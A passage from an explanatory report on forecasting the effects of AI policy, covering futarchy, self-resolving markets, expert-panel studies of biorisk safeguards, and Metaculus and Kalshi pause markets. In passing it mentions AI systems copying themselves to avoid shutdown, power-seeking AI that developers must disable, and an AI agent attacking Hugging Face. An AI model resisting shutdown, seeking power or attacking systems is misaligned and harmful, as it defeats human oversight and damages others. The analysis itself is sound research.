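where c is the value of each unit of improvement and e is everything else that the policy does to the goal. When a policy improves the proxy, choosing by the proxy gives the right answer as long as e is not a harm larger than the first term. In this case the rule would be worth adopting if it raised the chance of a catastrophe by less than 0.15 percentage points. The proxy is always a safe guide if the policy affects the goal only through the proxy, and every unit of improvement does the same amount of good.

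A strong past correlation between incidents and the risk of catastrophe doesn't show that a rule that reduces incidents will also reduce that risk. Careful companies may have had both fewer incidents and a lower risk of catastrophe, but a rule that reduces incidents by hiding faults doesn't make a company careful.

Searching through many proposals makes the problem worse. Suppose that the proposals' real benefits and the errors in measuring them are independent and follow bell curves around zero with equal spread. On average, half of the winning proposal's apparent benefit will then be error, even if traders forecast the measure perfectly. In his futarchy paper, Hanson recognises that decisions would magnify measurement errors, but replies that businesses manage similar problems when they pay staff by results, and that anyone who learns from crude statistics takes the same risk.

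Suri raised a related worry, Goodhart's law, which says that an indicator stops being a good measure once people target it. Hanson replied that every system has some measure of who wins, and that politicians already game votes. This is true, but voters can punish a politician for a harm nobody thought to list, while a contract pays only on the outcomes listed in its terms.

The futarchy paper also discusses teachers who neglect whatever the tests leave out when their pay depends on test scores. Hanson thinks a welfare measure can avoid this problem by including things that are hard to measure, because traders, unlike teachers, don't have to put hidden effort into producing the result. He would include expert rankings of the beauty of city centres, for example. The outcome measure for a market on AI could include a rough expert estimate of long-term danger. But AI companies put hidden effort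 into the results on which traders bet, so they could neglect whatever the measure leaves out, much as the teachers do.

### Later judgements and later forecasts

The contracts could pay on what a panel of experts decides later, instead of on a formula fixed in advance. For example, a panel in 2032 could rate how dangerous AI had become on a scale from 0 to 100, using kinds of evidence that no one had thought of in 2027.

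The legal scholar Michael Abramowicz proposed a system of this kind, called predictocracy, in which traders forecast the judgement of later evaluators. In a debate quoted by Hanson, Abramowicz said it was unclear whether the evaluators' errors about a policy's results would be worse than the legislature's errors in defining a welfare formula. The case for evaluators seems stronger for AI than usual, because a formula written today could easily omit the harm that turns out to matter. But traders would forecast the evaluators' prejudices as well as their knowledge, and whoever appointed the evaluators would have great influence over the price.

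Hanson's futarchy paper proposes, as a compromise, a second market that forecasts welfare as the legislature will define it a year later. This market can veto a policy that looks good only under today's definition. If a trader notices that the incident measure leaves out some serious harm, she can bet that legislators will agree and add it.

Contracts can also pay on a later forecast. A contract might pay, in cents, the probability that a panel gives in 2030 to an AI catastrophe by 2050, so that traders wait a few years instead of more than 20. Human extinction becomes a possible subject too, since people will still be around to make the forecast. If the panel uses evidence well, its average future forecast equals the right forecast today. Suppose there is a one in four chance of bad news that would lead it to say 9%, and that otherwise it will say 1%. The contract is worth

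0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3 cents,

which is also the current chance of a catastrophe. But someone who has good reason to think the true figure is 6% gains nothing from the contract if her reasons won't have persuaded the panel by 2030.

### Markets that settle themselves

Some designs use no panel and pay traders according to the market's own final forecast. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) gives questions about the effects of policies as an example of what such a market could answer.

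In their design, traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and report their own. After each report the market closes with a small probability. Everyone except the last few traders receives a payment that depends on how much she improved the forecast, judged by the final one. Suppose the question is whether a licensing law would lower the long-term risk from AI, and a trader raises the forecast from 50% to 60%. With the liquidity parameter b at $100 and a final forecast of 70%, she receives

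100 × (0.7 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.4/0.5)) = $6.07.

If the final forecast is 40%, she loses $6.10.

The last few traders receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading the final trader. Earlier traders are scored against the final forecast, which is a reasonable substitute for the truth because enough people with their own information trade after them. To get about 40 scored traders and ten on a flat fee, a sponsor would give the market a 1 in 50 chance of closing after each report.

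This design could solve the main difficulty with conditional markets. The contracts don't depend on any outcome, so there are no refunds, and traders can answer the causal question directly, even about a law that the legislature rejects. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by lying if she expects everyone else to be honest. They assume that traders are perfectly rational and care only about their average payment. They also assume that traders share a common prior, so traders with the same information would give the same probabilities, and that each trader's private evidence is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed.

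In other equilibria, everyone repeats the same forecast regardless of the evidence, which pays nothing, or everyone swaps the meanings of "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues consider these equilibria less plausible and call for experiments.

A common prior is an especially doubtful assumption for AI, where researchers who have read the same papers disagree about whether to expect catastrophe by default. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, considered self-resolving markets for a system in which people bet on claims and on how strongly one claim bears on another. They concluded that such markets are not truthful in general if traders have different priors. Suppose a trader believes the answer is 60%, but thinks the final trader is equally likely to come from her own camp, which will say 60%, or from a rival camp, which will say 10%. If she can't influence either camp,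 her most profitable report is the average, 35%.

Brown and McCormick also point out that the design requires traders to have no stake in the answer and forecasts to have no effect on the outcome. A laboratory with a model to release has a stake, and forecasts in a binding market affect the outcome whenever the decision will change what is being forecast. If accounts are anonymous, one person might make all of the last few trades. Srinivasan and colleagues mention that a sponsor could have trusted experts trade last, but the market would then depend on a panel again.

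*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a market on scientific replications that organisers settled at its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market had correctly predicted 75% of the results, but the review points out that this isn't evidence for self-resolving markets, because the traders had expected real results to settle their bets. The review compares a self-resolving market to a bubble, with no underlying value, and finds no other reason to expect one to work. The 2023 proof does provide a reason, but only for traders who meet its assumptions.

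### Hanson's welfare measure

Hanson calls his measure of national welfare GDP+. The simplest version averages the square root of gross domestic product (GDP) over future years, giving later years less weight. A more detailed version divides the population into groups, takes the square root of each group's share of GDP and adds the results. If AI raised one group's income from 64 to 81 and lowered another's from 36 to 25, GDP would rise from 100 to 106, but the sum of the square roots would stay at 14, so the measure would show no improvement. Voters could choose different groups or weights and also penalise violations of people's rights.

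The proposal relies on separating values from beliefs. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Hanson said that democracy combines both people's values and their information, and that he wants to change only how it handles information.

Critics object that values and beliefs don't separate cleanly. Someone who tells a pollster that she values hospitals may really value health and believe that hospitals provide it. Similarly, voters might ask for their country to lead the world in AI because they believe this would keep them safe. If legislators put AI leadership into the welfare measure, the market will choose policies that achieve it, even if every trader knows that it makes the country less safe.

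Experts who design the measure can also build their own opinions into it. The economist Charles Manski warned in a 2025 working paper that economists often assume welfare functions that are far from what people want, and sometimes choose them to justify policies they already favour.

Suri doubted that a country could agree on one value. Hanson replied that anyone who chooses consistently has to combine all values into a single scale, and that futarchy needn't improve how people vote on values as long as it doesn't make that voting worse. His blog post *Beware Value Talk* argues that for most decisions we already know roughly what we value and mainly lack facts. A commenter objected that "we" hides the conflict between what one person wants and what is good for others.

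The futarchy paper also has a more practical answer. Legislators would start with a simple measure and test each proposed change on real or hypothetical decisions to see which version gave better results. Peter McCluskey suggested a variant in which private groups would propose formulas and traders would bet on which one would best match the later verdicts of juries or legislators on a random sample of these decisions. These tests could expose the mistake about AI leadership if legislators had to compare a safe country that came second with a dangerous one that came first. They wouldn't settle disagreements about values, such as how much present growth to give up for the safety of future generations.

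### Measures for four AI interventions

These measures avoid the worst of the problems above, but each has a serious weakness of its own.

| Intervention | Possible measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing law for frontier models | Deaths and losses involving AI over three years, from death records and insurance claims | A few years of ordinary accidents may reveal little about the risk of a catastrophe |
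| Pause on frontier training | A panel's forecast, two years after the decision, of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 | Traders profit by predicting the panel's opinion, including its mistakes |
| Release of a new model | Change in the company's value, minus an independent estimate of first-year damage that it won't pay for | Assessors may not trace harm back to the model, and later harm to others doesn't count |
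| Compulsory incident reporting | Failure rate in a yearly audit of 200 randomly chosen AI systems | Auditors find only the failures they test for, and companies may prepare their systems for the tests |

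## What have expert and forecaster panels said AI policies would do?

Researchers have also estimated the effects of AI policies by asking panels of experts and experienced forecasters for conditional forecasts. Panellists have no money tied up in bets that might be refunded, so an organiser can pay them the same hourly fee to think about an unlikely policy as about any other.

The fee rewards effort rather than accuracy, though. As in a market, only the forecast for the policy the government chose can be checked against what happens. Panellists may also infer, as traders do, that a legislature that pauses AI training has seen something alarming.

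### Observing a policy or imposing it

An organiser can rule out that inference by wording the question carefully. In the earlier pause example, a well-informed panel would give very different answers to these two versions:

| Wording | Risk with a pause | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|
| "Suppose you learn that the legislature has adopted (or rejected) a pause." | 22.7% | 10.6% |
| "Suppose a random draw imposes (or blocks) a pause, and everything before the draw happens as you would otherwise expect." | 11.8% | 15.5% |

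The panel considers an observed policy under the first wording and imagines somebody imposing one under the second. It can answer the second version even if no legislature ever chooses a policy by random draw, whereas an exchange would then have to refund every bet.

Words such as "if", "given" and "conditional on" leave each panellist to choose an interpretation. If half the panel chose each one, the average answers would be about 17% with a pause and 13% without, and the pause would still look harmful. Asking both questions is safer, and the difference between 22.7% and 11.8% shows how much of the 22.7% comes from what the vote reveals about the world.

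The question also has to specify what would happen without the policy. A panellist who imagines "no licensing law" might picture no regulation at all, a weaker law, or the same law passed a year later, and the estimated effect of licensing would differ in each case.

### A workshop in 2023

In spring 2023 Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models. About 20 professional forecasters and specialists in AI or AI policy took part. On average, only five or six of them answered each question. The write-up gives their median answer, with a warning not to treat it as authoritative.

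The participants didn't expect much regulation soon. They put the chance of limits on computing capacity by 2027 at 15%, compulsory reporting of large training runs by 2026 at 15%, and compulsory firmware to track how chips are used by 2028 at 7%. They gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would agree by 2030 to be open with each other about large training runs.

They also estimated the effects of some of these policies. One proposed policy would restrict calls to language models through their application programming interfaces (APIs), which an AI agent built on such a model needs for recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement here means that the agent rewrites the software that directs it and so becomes more capable. Another proposal, export controls on models, would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to publish a model above a certain level of capability.

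| Policy | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API restrictions | 7% | Recursive self-improvement | 90% | 67% |
| API restrictions and export controls together | 5% | Recursive self-improvement | 90% | 60% |
| Limits on computing capacity | 15% | More than ten leading AI developers in 2030 | 51% | 68% |

Metaculus concluded that working for API restrictions could have a high impact. Taken at face value, the numbers imply that a campaign that raised the chance of restrictions from 7% to 17% would lower the overall chance of recursive self-improvement from 88.4% to 86.1%.

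The numbers also imply that API restrictions would do little by themselves. If there is a 7% chance of API restrictions and a 5% chance of both policies, there is a 2% chance of API restrictions without export controls. The 67% is then an average of the 60% for both policies and an unknown x for API restrictions alone:

(5 × 60% + 2 × x) / 7 = 67%, which gives x = 84.5%.

By this calculation, API restrictions alone lower the risk by only about 6 points. But medians from five or six people need not be consistent with each other in the way one person's probabilities should be, and a small change in the 7% or the 5% would change x a lot.

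The workshop asked about outcomes conditional on whether a policy "had been implemented", so its participants were observing a policy. Their other answers suggest that this matters. They put the chance of American limits on training compute by 2025 at 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and at 10% otherwise. (A disaster counted as moderate if it made a senior official of a major power express public concern.) Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe was 40%. Then news that limits had passed should have raised it to

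(0.4 × 0.30) / (0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.10) = 67%.

API restrictions might similarly pass mainly in worlds where agents have already caused trouble. The 67% in the table would then be too high an estimate of what would happen if somebody imposed them today, and the restrictions would work better than the 23-point gap suggests. If they passed mainly where governments and companies were already careful, the gap would overstate their effect.

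Some of the workshop's forecasts can now be checked. The participants gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, by 2027, and in 2024 Meta and DeepSeek both published models that matched it on standard tests. The 15% chance of compulsory reporting also looks too low. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs to the government, although President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The participants were right to doubt that the United States would limit training compute by 2025. They gave a 40% chance that both major candidates would meaningfully discuss AI in a 2024 presidential debate, and the subject barely came up. They also gave even odds that three of the largest laboratories would jointly promise to restrain development or deployment, and that forecast runs until the end of 2026.

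None of these results tests an estimate of what a policy would do.

### Safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, runs larger panels. It usually combines experts with superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. In its 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

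The median expert put this risk at 0.3%. The researchers then asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and to say how two sets of safeguards would change the risk. The first would keep frontier models closed, so that outsiders couldn't download and modify them, and protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The second would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

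| Scenario | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumptions | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protected models and compulsory screening | 0.4% |

Based on the differences between these medians, the safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI adds, or about 89%. The experts also expected the two sets of measures to bring the risk close to its original level if AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts.

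This comparison is less vulnerable to confounding than the workshop's. The most obvious confounder is danger from AI, which could influence both the safeguards and the epidemics, but the figures of 1.25% and 0.4% are both conditional on the same AI capability. An exchange could control for a confounder in the same way, by adding it to the condition in extra markets. Smaller confounders could remain. An expert who wondered why governments had made screening compulsory might picture a foiled attack, which would raise her estimate of the risk with safeguards. She might instead picture unusually competent governments, which would lower her estimate because they would also be good at containing outbreaks.

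Experts and superforecasters both expected safeguards to help a lot, which is a good sign. But they were forecasting a world none of them had seen, in which people would have spent two or three years trying to evade those safeguards. "Compulsory screening" could mean a thorough check of every order or a form that customers fill in, so the forecast is useful only to a government that plans to do what the experts had in mind.

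### Retraining, basic income and a Manhattan Project

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of a study that asked people to imagine imposing a policy. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents estimated the "marginal effect" of six policies on growth and on the share of adults in the labour force. They considered each policy in isolation, first under their own expectations about AI and then under a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

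Economists expected support for retraining to raise labour force participation in the rapid scenario by 1 percentage point in 2030, or about 2.76 million people, and to add 0.2 points to annual growth. They expected the same boost to growth from a "Manhattan Project" for AI, with about $120 billion a year of federal spending on research and infrastructure. Universal basic income was the only policy they expected to reduce participation substantially, by 2 points. The other three policies they assessed were a tax on computing power, a job guarantee and more modern unemployment insurance.

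A conditional market could hardly have produced the retraining estimate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists gave retraining a 10% chance of adoption and the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1.4%, and an exchange would refund about 70 bets for every one it settled. Governments would probably be more willing to pay for retraining if AI were advancing rapidly, which would make refunds rarer but would also confound the price. Karger and colleagues avoided both problems by fixing the scenario and asking for a marginal effect.

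The survey also shows why it is risky to infer AI's effect from a scenario forecast alone. Respondents expected participation to fall from 62% today to 55% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, but they attributed only about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to around 10 million jobs. Treating the whole 7-point fall as AI's effect would roughly double their estimate of it.

Nobody will be able to check the retraining estimate from national statistics. In the rapid scenario, economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. Even a range a third as wide for 2030 would hide a 1-point effect. A randomised trial of retraining would be a much better test, although one with a few thousand people wouldn't show what would happen to wages if millions retrained at once.

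Respondents also said which policies they supported, separately from what they expected the policies to do. This is roughly the division between values and beliefs that Hanson wants. Economists expected basic income to reduce participation more than any other policy would, yet 37.4% of them supported it and only 13.7% supported a job guarantee. Among the public, 57.1% supported a job guarantee. Because support depended on more than expected effects on growth and jobs, an organiser who wanted to know which policy to adopt would have to ask about other outcomes too.

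The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel called LEAP. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and successful forecasters, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. In May and June 2026 the panel answered questions about major harms from AI, many of them under specific scenarios for AI progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* says that this allowed it to "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. The forecasts may not fully isolate that risk, because a world with rapid progress may also have fiercer competition between companies or less regulation, and forecasts for that world include their effects too. A policy that slowed progress wouldn't necessarily remove those effects.

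### Which questions would change a forecast?

Human extinction is a hard subject for any panel because nobody can score the forecasts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for earlier events that would change how likely people think extinction is. The paper defined the final outcome as AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability of the final outcome, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would shift that estimate substantially. Each person chose two to five of these events and said how much each would raise or lower the risk. The answers form a conditional tree, with the final outcome at the bottom and the events that bear on it above. In an example with made-up numbers, learning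 that someone has been vaccinated halves her estimated chance of infection, and then learning that she has been exposed to the disease multiplies it by 3.5.

McCaslin and colleagues used the interviews to write 75 questions precise enough for a referee to settle. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event, and the chance of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, meaning how much a forecaster expects to change her mind about extinction on learning the answer. They divided this by the highest possible value to make scores comparable, so a score is the share of her uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average.

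McCaslin and colleagues note that there is more than one way to express this mathematically. One formula that fits the description uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Write p for the chance of extinction, c for the chance of the event, p₁ for the chance of extinction if the event happens and p₀ for the chance if it doesn't. Then

share removed = [H(p) − c × H(p₁) − (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p),

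where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance and thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system will cause a disaster by 2030. Her estimate of extinction would rise to 3% if the disaster happened and fall to 0.78% if it didn't. Learning whether it happened would remove, on average, 2.8% of her uncertainty about extinction. If she gave the disaster only a 0.1% chance, it could still triple her estimate, but the average reduction would be about 0.02%, because she would almost certainly learn very little.

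The real scores were also low. These are averages across the superforecasters for some of the best questions from the interviews, followed by two of the best from a comparison group of popular questions on forecasting sites:

| Question | Source | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many citizens of money, votes, movement or internet access, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
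| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power, at a cost above $5 million, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Researchers succeed at "superalignment" | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |
| Governments restrict computing power | Forecasting sites | 0.13% |

Among questions that settle by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison favours the interview questions, because the interviewees were trying to find events that would change their minds about extinction, and most people who wrote the popular questions weren't. The exact ratio is also unreliable, because it is based on eight forecasters who gave some of their answers in a minute or less. The researchers have since posted several of their best questions on open forecasting sites.

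A question can score low even if the policy would have a substantial effect. In the pause example, suppose the legislature adopts a pause 17% of the time in a dangerous world and 10% of the time in a benign one. The risk of an incident is then about 15% both when the legislature adopts a pause and when it doesn't. A forecaster would learn almost nothing about the risk from the legislature's decision, so the question would score close to zero, even though imposing a pause would cut the risk from 15.5% to 11.8%. The 0.13% for restrictions on computing power could mean that the superforecasters thought restrictions unlikely, ineffective, or effective but likely to come only when AI was already dangerous.

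A high score doesn't show that an event causes anything either. McCaslin and colleagues say that the links in a tree can be causal but need not be, and that they didn't ask interviewees which ones were. Will Aldred, who wrote the report on the 2023 workshop, raised this point in reply to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. He noted that experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a warning shot, such as AI systems freezing the assets of many citizens. A warning shot is evidence that AI is dangerous, he wrote, but it could also frighten governments into acting, and he didn't find it obvious which effect was larger. The experts' numbers combine the two, so someone deciding whether to publicise a near miss can't use them to work out what the publicity would do.

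### When the panel disagrees with itself

A panel's answer to a policy question also depends heavily on who is on it. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It brought together 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to one another. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

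The two groups' forecasts hardly changed. The median fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics. The researchers don't think misunderstanding explains the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds the most. For instance, the sceptics would worry more if the testing organisation METR, or a similar group, found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The concerned group would worry less if AI progressed for years without such a finding. But one of the leading cruxes was expected to close the gap between a typical pair of participants by only 1.2 points out of 22.7, or about 5%. A much better crux may not exist, because people who expected the next few years to settle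 the matter would probably disagree less already.

This gap would carry over to almost any policy. Suppose both groups agreed that a treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe. The concerned group would expect it to cut the risk by 10 percentage points and the sceptics by 0.06 points, a more than 160-fold difference. A government weighing the treaty against its economic cost could find it worthwhile or not depending on which panel it chose. Panels can therefore be more useful for estimating relative effects, such as "halves the risk", than absolute ones, as long as the government has another way to estimate the risk itself.

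Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern in economics. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different beliefs about what very capable AI would do, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. We will learn which scenario happened as time passes, but the larger disagreement about AI's effects may take much longer to resolve.

### Testing a panel against an experiment

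Panels have faced at least one fair test of whether they can forecast a causal effect in this field. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, who had eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use language models from mid-2025. Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted how many novices in each group would complete the three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, reported the medians:

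| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The researchers assigned access at random, so the last column compares the predicted effects with an actual causal effect, and confounding can't explain the errors. All three predictions overestimated how much the language models would help. The virologists' predictions of novices' performance were the least accurate for both groups, but their errors partly cancelled, so their medians implied a smaller effect than the whole panel's did.

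The trial's estimate is imprecise. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, and a rough 95% range for the true effect runs from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 7. That is enough to reject the panel's forecast of a 15-point gain, but not a modest benefit. The differences between the three kinds of forecaster weren't statistically significant, so they are weak grounds for choosing superforecasters over virologists for a panel.

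The panel also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. By comparison, the safeguards in the 2025 study changed the median expert's estimate about threefold. Sixty-five people answered again after hearing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked the panel to imagine a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%.

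People may not change their minds as much as they predict, though. In the 2025 study the median expert said that the risk of an epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Someone who gives both figures can't think the condition more than 20% likely, because

0.3% ≥ P(condition) × 1.5%.

Most participants didn't expect it to happen until after 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025. If the experts' conditional forecast accurately predicted their later beliefs, estimates made after that date should have been near 1.5%. The median in Parry and colleagues' first survey, which came later and covered a slightly broader outcome, was still 0.3%.

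The two surveys had different panels, and the second panel may have expected stronger safeguards or not known about o3's result, so comparing them isn't a clean test. A hypothetical event may also look more important when a survey asks about it directly than when it happens amid a lot of other news. If so, the estimated benefit of safeguards could be inflated too, since it also comes from asking people to imagine one change at a time. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as their questions settle in 2030, whether forecasters update as much as they said they would. The same check would work for policies that governments adopt.

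### From a forecast to a decision

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive says that conditional policy forecasts, such as estimates of how much a safeguard would reduce a risk, are often the most helpful kind for decision makers, but that fitting them to those people's needs remains one of the field's big challenges. Recruiting and questioning a panel takes months, and a bill may change before the panel reports on it. The institute says that it has advised government agencies and that its work has informed AI companies' safety policies. Most of the details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which conditional forecasts, if any, changed a decision.

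## What have open forecasting platforms shown about conditional questions on AI?

On Metaculus, the public can answer the kind of conditional question that researchers put to panels. In February 2023 the site introduced conditional pairs, which a user builds from two existing yes-or-no questions. The parent question supplies the condition, and the child question supplies the outcome. Forecasters estimate the chance of the child twice, first assuming that the parent resolves yes and then assuming that it resolves no. In an example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent is whether Microsoft's Bing will have 5% of the search market by March 2024, and the child is whether the value of Google's owner, Alphabet, will fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance of that fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't.

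Once the parent question resolves, Metaculus annuls the forecasts for the branch that didn't happen. It scores the other branch like any ordinary question when the child question resolves. As in a market with refunds, forecasters have little reason to work on an unlikely branch. The published figure is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, so a single participant can't move it far, however rich or well informed.

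Metaculus hopes that conditional pairs will help people understand the effects of policy decisions, but it also invites pairs whose questions merely share a common cause. Pairs built from existing questions can also put events in the wrong order. In one suggested pair, the parent was that the United States would not ban TikTok before 2024, and the child was that TikTok's American business would be sold by then. A sale would have removed much of the reason for a ban, so the outcome could have caused the condition. Metaculus later allowed child questions with numerical answers, but the parent must still be a yes-or-no question.

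### The Conditional Cup

The *Conditional Cup* (2023), a Metaculus tournament for conditional pairs, ran from 18 October 2023 to the end of 2024. The organisers planned to post one pair a week, about 60 in all, and to name a first champion of conditional forecasting. In March 2025 Metaculus listed 50 questions for the tournament. Two web searches found no announcement of a champion and no summary of the results.

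Even if all 50 pairs had settled, the results would have been only a rough test of accuracy. Metaculus would have scored 50 conditional forecasts, one from each pair. If every forecast was 30% and exactly right, and the outcomes were independent, anywhere from 9 to 21 of the events could easily have happened. A forecaster could also have done well by ignoring the condition and entering the child question's ordinary probability in both branches. It would be more useful to check whether the conditional forecasts beat the ordinary forecasts for the same child questions on the same day.

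### What counts as a pause?

In January 2026, Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that the large exchanges may lack the questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether selling American chips to China would help it win the AI race. The writer Richard Hanania once hoped that bets on economic growth under each party would settle political arguments, but he now sees little betting on such fundamental questions.

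Many events could serve as conditions. Metaculus' *Regulation of AI* (2023) is a series of 42 questions about what governments might do, and several markets estimate the chance of a pause. The pause markets are not conditional, but they show how much the wording of a condition matters.

ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027* showed a price of 10% on 3 June 2026 for a Kalshi contract covering xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. About $5,000 had been traded in total, including $4 in the previous day. Five days later the price was 13%, the figure quoted earlier. In July an AI agent based on OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI then halted training of its latest models for two weeks, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

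Kalshi's contract terms, *AIPAUSE*, require only that one of the four companies has "paused development or training on any model" for safety reasons. They set no minimum length for the pause, so OpenAI's halt appears to qualify. If Kalshi agreed, someone who had bought at 10 cents would make 90 cents per contract. The rules shown by Solflare bar the companies' employees and anyone with inside information from trading, so the people who knew most about OpenAI's safety problems could not have moved the June price.

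Other questions about a pause have different resolution criteria. Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development due to safety concerns* had three traders and stood at 25% in May 2026. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* copied a Metaculus question with an end-of-2025 deadline. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium* is about a policy that governments would have to enforce. The table applies each question's criteria to a halt like OpenAI's, ignoring deadlines.

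| Question | What has to happen | Would a two-week halt like OpenAI's count? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, AI company pauses | A named company pauses work on any model for safety reasons | Apparently yes |
| Manifold, major tech company pauses or limits AI | A company with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or revenue above $50 billion takes a concrete step, mainly for safety | Depends on whether a private company's valuation counts as market capitalisation |
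| Manifold, pause on large training runs | A named laboratory announces a pause of all runs above a certain size, for any length of time | Only if the halt covered every such run |
| Manifold, international moratorium | Binding or enforced limits on training frontier systems | No |

Suppose an exchange had used Kalshi's terms as the condition for a market on serious AI incidents. One company's two-week halt would have met the condition, so bets in the with-pause market would stand, but the price would be little help to a legislator considering a six-month pause across the industry. The attack by an AI agent that preceded the halt would also be a confounder.

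By 10 October, Polymarket traders saw a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training before the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). The article warns investors that a pause would hit suppliers of chips and power. That warning is a conditional forecast, but the 40% is only the chance of a pause. An investor would also want to know how far those suppliers' shares would fall if Anthropic paused.

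Laws raise the same problem of wording. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, estimated the chance that the United States would enact an AI safety statute or executive order in 2026 at anywhere from about 80% down to 5%, depending on the judging criteria. Even a clearly worded condition may not be met. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training runs* had 80 traders and resolved no in January 2025. In a conditional market on the effects of those restrictions, the exchange would have refunded every bet conditional on their becoming law.

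### Conditioning on survival

In Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason*, traders assume a good outcome and bet on its cause, the reverse of the usual order. In July 2025 its 27 traders gave 42% to an AI winter (a long slump in AI progress), 30% to a benign superintelligence, 15% to an effective international moratorium and 13% to other reasons.

These numbers don't rank the options by how well they would work. Suppose a moratorium would make survival certain but has only a 2% chance of adoption, and that the overall chance of survival is 80%. Then the chance that there was a moratorium, given that humanity survived, is

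0.02 × 1 / 0.8 = 2.5%.

An excellent policy would look unimportant if nobody expected governments to adopt it. The market also resolves according to a judgement about why humanity survived, based on public evidence and expert opinion, so traders have to forecast that judgement.

### Does shutting down a dangerous AI make things worse?

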